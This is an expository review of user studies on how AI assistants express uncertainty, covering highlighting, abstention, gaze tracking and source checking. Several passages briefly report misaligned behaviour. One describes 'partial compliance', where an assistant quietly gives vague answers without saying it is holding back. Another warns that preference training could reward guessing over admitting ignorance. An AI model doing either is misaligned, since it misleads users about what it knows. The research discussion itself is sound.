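When some parts of an answer carry a warning, readers may assume that the system has checked the rest. Several participants in a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

This assumption is partly reasonable. Suppose that a share *e* of an assistant's statements are wrong, and that its highlights cover a share *s* of the wrong statements and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of unmarked statements that are wrong is then:

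$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

If 10 of 100 statements are wrong, and 80% of the wrong statements and 20% of the right ones are highlighted, then 26 statements are highlighted. Only two of the other 74 (2.7%) are wrong. A reader with time to check 26 statements would find eight errors by checking the highlighted ones, compared with an average of 2.6 by choosing at random. But a reader who had planned to check all 100 and now checks only the highlighted ones would miss two errors.

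Highlighting also can't mark missing text. One of the programming tasks was to convert numbers to base 7, and the edit-based highlights correctly marked an extra "0" in the code. Deleting it made the program pass the tests, but the program still lacked the code for a special case. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the incomplete program, as did three of the ten who saw low-probability highlights and two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the oversight. In a written answer, highlighting would likewise fail to mark a missing warning about a drug's side effects.

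Programmers in the study may have said that they trusted unmarked code, but there is little sign that highlights made them edit it less. With edit-based highlights, they left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. When those are excluded, the study's averages imply that programmers without highlights also left about 87% of tokens unchanged.

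The danger is greater when the errors that escape marking are the ones a model makes most confidently. Zhang and colleagues trained their program to predict how much a model's answers vary. For each claim in an answer, they generated 20 more answers to the same question, and another model decided whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The uncertainty score was the number of contradictions divided by the number of answers that took a position:

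$$u = \frac{n_{\text{con}}}{n_{\text{sup}} + n_{\text{con}}}$$

Suppose an assistant wrongly writes that the first Eddystone lighthouse was lit in 1759. If 14 of 20 other answers give 1698 and six give 1759, the score is 0.7 and the date would get a highlight. If all 20 give 1759, the score is zero, the same as for a correct date repeated every time. The score would also be zero if only three answers mentioned the date and all three gave 1759.

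A program trained on such scores therefore learns to treat consistent errors as certain, even if the model's internal activity contains some trace of them. Token probabilities have the same problem, because a model that nearly always writes 1759 also gives it a high probability. In Zhang and colleagues' human check, 5.8% of the claims with the lowest disagreement were wrong. Of those with high disagreement, 22.3% were right, so many warnings would be false alarms.

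A tool that ranks passages by how doubtful they are, instead of marking only some of them, might make readers less likely to assume the rest is safe. But it would still rank a date that the model consistently gets wrong near the bottom. Comparing each claim with an outside source, as the scores in the Beyoncé example were meant to do, could catch such an error because the source doesn't depend on the model's memory. This works only if the source is reliable and covers the claim, so the display would need to distinguish text that has passed the check from text that hasn't been checked.

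## Experiments in which the assistant declines to answer

When an answer consists of a single doubtful fact, the assistant can't omit that fact and still answer, so it has to abstain. It may also decline because its developers trained it to turn down harmful requests. *Cannot or Should Not?* separates these two kinds of refusal and notes that existing classifications often cover only the second. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, calls both "abstention", while many user studies call both "refusal". Users' reactions to one may not carry over to the other, because turning down a request as harmful can imply a judgement of the person who asked, which "I don't know" does not.

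### Correct, fabricated and missing answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people react to abstentions, correct answers and fabricated ones. Their 599 American participants each saw replies to 18 general questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to every question. The abstentions read "I'm unable to answer that question", or a trivial variation of it. Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

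Participants were in five groups. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. In every group, half of the remaining answers were correct and half were fabricated. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct answers | Fabricated answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
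| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

All four groups that saw abstentions liked correct answers best, then fabricated ones, then abstentions. Participants rated the accuracy of the fabricated answers at about 3.1 out of 5 and that of the correct ones at about 3.9. They were therefore more satisfied with answers they had some doubts about than with no answer.

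This doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. A rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so participants thought the false answers were moderately accurate, and nobody told them which ones were false. Their satisfaction with both kinds of answer was only about a tenth of a point below the accuracy they perceived. The satisfaction question also referred to "the AI's answer", which an abstention doesn't contain. Participants had not chosen the questions and had no use for the answers, so a false answer did them no harm.

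In a questionnaire at the end, participants' average agreement was 4.12 with the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and 3.03 with the statement that they would rather get some answer than none. The paper marks the first statement as reverse-coded, so this comparison assumes that 4.12 is the average before reversal. If so, many people approve of refusing in principle but dislike it when an assistant refuses to answer them.

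### Giving a reason

Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction with abstentions by 0.68 points in the groups that saw two abstentions, but by only 0.18 points in the groups that saw four, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent abstention. But the study used only two reasons, so participants who were given reasons for four abstentions read each one twice and may have tired of the repeated wording rather than the abstentions. When the assistant gave no reason, the number of abstentions didn't affect satisfaction, perhaps because ratings were already close to the minimum.

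In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of declining in two studies, one about a model's technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating, and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated a "diverting" style.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied only refusals of potentially harmful requests. They gave 480 people a harmless or malicious motive for each of several requests and asked them to rate the replies. Participants rated flat refusals worst and refusals that gave a reason or redirected the user somewhat better. They rated "partial compliance" best of these, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. They still preferred a full answer to all of these, even when their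 assigned motive was malicious.

Partial compliance shows why refusing to avoid harm and declining for lack of knowledge need separate studies. In partial compliance, the assistant gives deliberately vague, general information without saying that it is holding something back. This may be a tactful way to avoid helping someone do harm. But if an assistant did this when it didn't know the answer, it would hide its lack of knowledge, which is what the user most needed to be told.

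When an assistant abstains, its reason can help the user decide what to do next, whereas a reason for refusing a harmful request explains a rule. A user who reads "I found conflicting information" might compare sources, and one who reads "I couldn't find enough" might look elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues found no difference in ratings between these two reasons, but they gave participants nothing to look up. They also assigned the reasons regardless of what the models had found. A real assistant would first need a way to tell which reason was true.

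### Effects on the assistant's other answers

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust an assistant's other answers more when it sometimes says "I don't know", as they might if abstaining made it seem more selective. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 in the group without abstentions and between 3.86 and 3.92 in the other groups, and none of these differences was significant. They also did not think the abstaining systems were more confident in their answers.

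The researchers take this to mean that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement. But abstaining didn't reflect good judgement in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group, however often the system abstained. Users would therefore have been wrong to trust the remaining answers more. An assistant that abstained mainly when it was likely to be wrong would give more accurate answers the rest of the time, and users might eventually notice.

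The groups also gave similar ratings to the system as a whole, despite their dislike of individual abstentions. The exception was people with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Among people one standard deviation above the average on this trait, those who saw no abstentions rated the system 0.41 points higher than those who saw some. People high in this trait were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from fabricated ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people low in the trait. The users most likely to prefer an assistant that always answers may therefore also be the most easily misled by its false answers.

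*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which measured decisions instead of ratings. The analysis included 455 people, who each made eight choices about personal finance. For each choice, they picked an option, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their minds. One group instead saw "No advice available" on two choices, picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. Everyone received advice on the last two choices, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

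| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and everyone else, although the small drop for everyone else could by itself be due to chance. When experts had first chosen a poor option, those who always got advice and those whose assistant sometimes abstained followed advice about equally often before the first abstention. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% among those who always got advice but held up among the others. Abstaining seems to have kept experts from losing interest in the advice. Experts whose assistant sometimes abstained also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

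The AI gave the comparison group advice on the two occasions when the other group saw an abstention. It recommended a different good option each time, even to people who had already chosen well, and some of the experts may have found this pointless. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that disagreement with the AI explained the decline, but a group that received only useful advice would have been a better test.

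Experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise, which fits the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected. People can evidently follow advice more often without thinking more highly of it. An exploratory analysis suggests that the experts' final choices also improved, which was possible because all the advice was good. If the AI had given bad advice on the last two choices, the same willingness to follow it would have been overreliance.

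### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An assistant that always has an answer can also affect whether people decide they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose it because it nearly always got these questions wrong, so following its advice couldn't count as sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

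In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Across all the conditions without payment for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the only experiment that measured it. These figures do not all come from one experiment, although The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents them as if they did. The pattern was the same throughout.

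In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". The table shows the experiment that reminded people of this rule at every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
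| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment led people with access to the AI to consult it less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to get more answers right. It also made them a little more willing to admit ignorance, but still far less willing than people without the AI. On these figures, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and the average person without it about 3 cents, while saying "I don't know" to all six would have cost nothing.

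Payment raised "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1% without payment.

The researchers may have missed some doubt because they counted tentative replies such as "green?" as answers, but the high confidence ratings suggest that this was not the main explanation. A bigger limitation is that the AI answered only one kind of question and was almost always wrong. The experiments don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when an assistant is usually right and doing so would often be sensible. They also compare only having an AI that answers and having no AI, so it remains untested whether people say "I don't know"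 more often after an assistant has said it.

### Satisfaction against accuracy

The ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment imply that abstaining would lower satisfaction even if it replaced only wrong answers. The group that saw nine correct and nine fabricated answers had an average satisfaction of 3.38. Replacing two of the fabricated answers with explained abstentions, at the ratings in the table, would lower the average to about 3.26. Nahar and colleagues worry that preference training could therefore reward guessing. Participants rated replies one at a time and did not choose between a guess and an abstention, so the experiment can't show how strongly such training would reward guessing.

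The conclusion is different if only right answers count. Suppose that users accept whatever the assistant tells them, and answer from their own knowledge when it abstains. The assistant should then abstain whenever it is less likely than the user to be right. On the film questions, people without the AI got 27.5% right, so the assistant should abstain when its chance of being right is below about 28%. Step 3.5 Flash was well below that level, so its users would have got more answers right if it had abstained.

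The assistant should abstain more often if mistakes also cost money. Under the ten-cent rule, people without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average. Someone who follows an assistant that has probability *p* of being right gains an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents per question, so they do worse than people without the AI when *p* is below 47.5%. An assistant that is 40% sure should therefore answer if only right answers count, but abstain if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. Satisfaction ratings don't reflect this difference, because people give them before they know what the answer will cost them.

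First-person hedges produced a similar conflict in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, making people more accurate but less willing to use the system again. The evidence on abstention comes from separate studies. None of them measured both satisfaction and accuracy when an assistant abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong.

### What a bare "I don't know" leaves out

When a person says "I don't know" after a long pause, listeners can guess that the speaker may still recognise the answer. A text-only assistant that writes "I'm unable to answer that question" gives no such hint. Delaying the reply wouldn't help much, since users of a text chat tend to interpret a wait as care or a technical fault. An assistant that has partial knowledge has to say so in words.

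Sampling an assistant's answer repeatedly can show what kind of partial knowledge it has. Suppose a developer makes an assistant abstain when fewer than 75% of its sampled answers agree, and someone asks when the first Eddystone lighthouse was lit. Ten samples might give 1698 five times, 1699 three times and 1696 twice, or they might give 1698 five times, 1759 three times and 1882 twice. The assistant would abstain in both cases, because the most common answer has only 50% of the samples. In the first case it could truthfully add that the date was probably in the late 1690s. In the second it could say that it has several dates and can't tell which belongs to the first tower, which gives the user something specific to look up. If the samples were ten unrelated years, a plain "I don't know" would be the right reply.

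*Know Your Limits* calls a reply that both declines and answers a partial abstention, and gives the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." This is close to the "I'm not sure, but it seems..." in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the gain in accuracy there is some evidence for partial abstention. Do and Geyer's vague biographies are also similar, but they gave readers no sign that anything was missing. A partial answer that states both what the assistant knows and what it doesn't still needs to be tested directly. One risk is that people will adopt the guess. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants readily switched from "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and some might do the same when the answer is labelled as a supposition.

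Asking a clarifying question is another alternative to abstaining, but it helps only when the uncertainty comes from the user's wording. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than people whose assistant didn't ask any. They rated the final responses slightly more useful (5.6 against 5.4 out of 7), but the differences in usefulness and trust could be due to chance. They also reported less need to double-check, which is a benefit if the question made the response more accurate but a danger if it only made the assistant seem attentive.

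Someone who asks when "the Eddystone lighthouse" was first lit could mean any of four towers, so a model's sampled answers might differ even if it could date all four correctly. If the assistant asked "Which tower do you mean?", the user's reply would remove the ambiguity, and the assistant could then give a date with confidence. But if the user had already specified the first tower and the assistant couldn't reliably date it, a clarifying question would only delay the "I don't know".

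## What readers notice: think-aloud, gaze and deployment studies

Asking people to rate a hedge draws their attention to it. To learn what readers notice unprompted, researchers can have them think aloud while reading, track their eyes, or record what they do with a working product. However, people who think aloud may read more suspiciously than usual, eye tracking can't show how readers interpreted the words, and a log of opened pages doesn't show why people opened them.

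### Warning signs in a plain answer

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models every day to read three texts each: a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the texts on topics that most people would recognise but know little about. Participants highlighted anything that seemed doubtful and explained why.

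Exact dates, numbers, names and titles often made participants suspicious. So did vague or under-explained wording, passages crammed with detail, and statements that seemed to contradict each other. Participants also relied on what they knew about the topic and what they believed about language models, for instance that models invent precise details. When they knew nothing about a topic, they tended to doubt whole passages. Deciding what to highlight could also be hard. One participant said, "I was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part."

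Like pauses in speech, these features were not added to express doubt. But a pause is useful because it is more common when the speaker is unsure, and the think-aloud results don't show whether the highlighted passages were wrong more often than the rest. Precision looks like a poor guide to accuracy, since "lit in 1698" and "lit in 1759" are equally precise and only one is right. Vagueness had the opposite effect in Do and Geyer's experiment, where readers trusted biographies more after the researchers made the doubtful parts vague. Those readers were not looking for problems, which may explain the difference.

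Apparent contradictions can mislead too. One participant wondered why a text said an object had been observed in 1054 but "first detected in 1968". If the text was about the Crab Nebula, both dates could be right, because astronomers recorded the exploding star in 1054 and discovered the pulsar it left behind in 1968.

A real contradiction is the closest of these features to a leaked sign, because it shows within one answer the kind of disagreement that a reader could otherwise find only by repeating the question.

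*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a think-aloud study in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. Those who noticed contradictions in its responses often asked follow-up questions to resolve them. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted them twice.

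In the experiment that followed, 308 people answered eight hard two-option questions after reading replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Of the 12 explanations the researchers prepared for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

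Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation. But participants still accepted most of these wrong answers, even though the reply was under 180 words and spotting the contradiction took no special knowledge.

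The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. It also matters that they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. In the Brazil example, it defended the false conclusion while citing roughly accurate figures. If it had also got the figures wrong, its explanation could have been consistent. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so in this small set a contradiction always meant an error, but readers had no such warning for nine of the 12 wrong answers.

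### A ranked list of doubts

Mei and colleagues used their think-aloud findings to design U-Lens, a tool that lists the doubtful passages in an answer, starting with the most doubtful. An entry can be as short as a date, or it can concern how two sentences relate. Clicking on an entry opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried U-Lens and a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to imagine preparing background material for a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. The same program estimated the reliability of sentences in both interfaces.

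| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Time to carry out each check (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Checks spent on passages without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens mainly helped people choose what to check. They were less successful at deciding whether the chosen passage was wrong. With U-Lens, about 97% of checks went to passages that contained an error, so calling every checked passage wrong would have been right nearly every time. Participants judged correctly in 72.5% of checks. Part of the gap may be because they could also record that they had been unable to verify a passage.

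The comparison can't show that ranking caused the improvement, because U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text, explained the doubts and suggested what to do about them. Its high success rate also depends on the answers tested, which a small model wrote and the researchers screened to exclude any that were nearly flawless. A list from a better model's answer would probably contain more false alarms, since there would be fewer errors to find.

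In interviews, 16 of the 18 participants described using the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. Thirteen said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But eight found the explanations repetitive or felt they contained too much information, and one said, "if I feel there is too much, I just will not read it."

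Some participants also neglected the unmarked text. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems the tool might have missed. The programmers in the earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also said they trusted unmarked code, though their edits showed little sign of it. The U-Lens interviews likewise show only what people believed they did, and the experiment didn't count the errors they overlooked in unmarked text.

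### Where people look

Readers can act on a hedge or a coloured date only if they look at it. No published eye-tracking study appears to cover hedges, percentages, highlighting or abstentions in an assistant's answers. The closest studies tracked people's eyes as they read ordinary answers, search summaries and labels about the use of AI.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 crowdworkers while they questioned language models about topics they had chosen. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but lingered near the beginning of long ones and progressed slowly. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer.

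These results suggest that readers are more likely to see "I'm not sure" at the start of a long answer than at the end. But webcams measure gaze much less precisely than laboratory equipment, so they could easily miss whether someone looked at a single "probably". The crowdworkers also had to rate each answer, which probably made them read more of it than they otherwise would.

Readers also tend to concentrate on an AI summary placed above ordinary search results. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, had 36 people complete ten search tasks on pages modelled on Google's. They looked at the summary for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ranked results below it for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. Per word, they looked at the summary about five times as long. They also looked at the part of the page visible without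 scrolling about four times as long as at the rest.

In written comments, eight participants mentioned needing to check AI summaries, and some described using the ranked results to do so. The study can't show whether people look at citations inside a summary, because the researchers removed the links to make the pages work with their equipment.

Labels disclosing AI use are the closest thing to an uncertainty cue that researchers have tested with an eye tracker. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, gave people news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. After a session without labels, one group saw a one-line label at the top of each article, and another saw a detailed one. Among the 30 people with usable recordings, those who saw the short label looked at the page about 19% longer in total than those who saw the detailed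 one, and their eyes made about 18% more jumps.

Prajod and colleagues think that the short label left readers wondering what the AI had done, so they searched the article for the answer. A bare "I'm not sure" might have a similar effect, since it also leaves out the reason. But a different group of about 15 people read each label, so one group may simply have contained slower readers. The study also didn't measure whether looking more improved readers' judgement.

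In the interviews, six of the 40 people recruited said they had not noticed or not read the label in at least one session, even though the researchers had told everyone to read it first. The researchers excluded these six from their analysis. An assistant's users get no such instruction, so they could easily miss a hedge more often.

Most participants preferred the detailed label, but some expected readers to skip it, as they skip cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short label that readers could expand. Several people in Mei and colleagues' think-aloud study also wanted details on demand. Such a design works only if readers ask for the details. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment on probability phrases, definitions that readers had to click or hover to see helped very little.

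Gaze might also reveal doubts that readers don't report. In *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking* (2020), 55 people looked less at false headlines than at true ones. A program that used only their eye movements distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.69. Yet Prajod and colleagues cite other studies in which readers looked longer at fake news than at real news, so how long a reader looks doesn't reliably indicate suspicion.

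### Who checks an answer

Looking at a warning matters most if it leads someone to check the answer. In the study of shaded words and reasoning diagrams, Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw the diagram clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. In other logs, many people had a fixed habit of checking or not checking, whatever the answer looked like.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on facts where online sources conflicted. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

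Eighty-two people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the remaining 54 did so for only some. But in their written comments, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool, but people seem to describe themselves as more selective than they are.

The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people opened one of these pages. The answers varied in warmth but contained no deliberate signs of uncertainty, and any warning signs in the wrong answers were not enough to guide people's checking. In the experiment with red numbers in car comparisons, by contrast, the colours increased follow-up queries mainly when the answer was wrong. A useful cue would have to change the behaviour of people who check nothing and also show people who check everything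 what they can safely skip.

People's own attitudes did predict checking. They were less likely to open pages other than AI tools if they trusted chatbots in general, and more likely to when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Thinking a question was hard helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and overall it was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

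People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once one source agreed with the chatbot. They had chosen questions for which misleading sources were easy to find. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may also have differed in other ways. The sample is also unusual, because many potential participants dropped out when asked to install the extension.

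Half of the participants saw a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They agreed with wrong answers more often than people who saw a neutral chatbot, but only seven people mentioned warmth in their comments. As in Goupil and colleagues' experiments on voices, how something is said can influence people who don't name it as a reason.

People often don't follow a chatbot's links to sources. Yazan and colleagues found that only 1% of the non-AI pages they recorded were ones the chatbot had linked to. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although four of the eight replies they received included some. Participants weren't allowed to search for themselves, so the links were their only means of checking.

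Links to sources still lowered agreement with Theta's wrong answers, from 78% to 68% when the answer came without an explanation. Among all wrong answers with links, people chose the right option 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they had not. This gap may exaggerate the benefit of clicking, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to click. Some participants also treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and one described their absence as "a red flag". An assistant that attached links to every answer could therefore lead people to trust its bad answers too.

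### An assistant that says "I don't know" at work

Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied a working product whose users asked their own questions. AVA answers questions about policy and development from a library of World Bank reports, and each claim has a citation that opens the relevant page. When the reports don't support an answer, it says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries signed up during the 2025 trial, and the researchers interviewed 20 users.

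Most interviewees welcomed the abstentions. One called "I don't know" "half of the answer", and others took it as a prompt to reword their question. Abstentions were received much less favourably in Nahar and colleagues' ratings. AVA's users needed facts they could defend at work, and its abstentions usually gave them something to try next.

Two interviewees saw abstention as a limitation of the system rather than as caution. One said after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another person found the phrase used to abstain rude and would have preferred a question such as "do you mean?" The interviews probably underestimate such complaints, because they included only people who had agreed to a follow-up. About 73% of users never came back for a second session, and the interviews can't show how many of them left because of an abstention.

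In the logs, the meaning of "I don't know" also depended heavily on how many reports AVA could search. At first it had about 50 reports and abstained on 40% to 70% of queries. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10%. Some users took an abstention as a sign of a gap in existing research, but in the early weeks it often meant only that nobody had added the right report yet. A message such as "I found nothing in the 50 reports I can search" would have prevented that mistake.

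Interviewees valued the citations even more than the abstentions, and 17 of the 20 gave them the highest rating for usefulness. They typically opened a citation only when a claim was surprising or contained a number, much as the readers in the think-aloud study picked out exact figures. None reported finding a citation that failed to support its claim, but they could have missed errors in unsurprising claims without numbers.

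### What products show and what developers ask for

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have displayed a notice near the text box warning that they can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it can't help readers decide which ones to doubt, just as a confidence rating of 70% on every answer couldn't. At best, it might persuade people who never check answers to start doing so.

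Citations vary with the answer, but they show where a claim is supposed to come from, not how likely it is to be true. Reliability marks on individual sentences have been less common. In 2023, Google gave its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, a button that compared an answer with search results. Sentences turned green if the search found similar content and orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant, so orange didn't distinguish a disputed claim from one the search couldn't check. The highlighting also appeared only if the user doubted the answer enough to press the button.

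Text-only assistants therefore express doubt mostly through the wording of their answers, and developers have published guidance on it. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. OpenAI was more specific in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It told them to hedge when their uncertainty was notable or likely to affect what the user did, especially if a mistake could cause harm. They were to use ordinary conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them.

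The same version of the Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't settle how a model should answer when it is uncertain about a date, because a hedged reply could turn out to be second best or second worst. The choice also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would specify those differences, but only for tasks where someone has decided how bad a mistake is.
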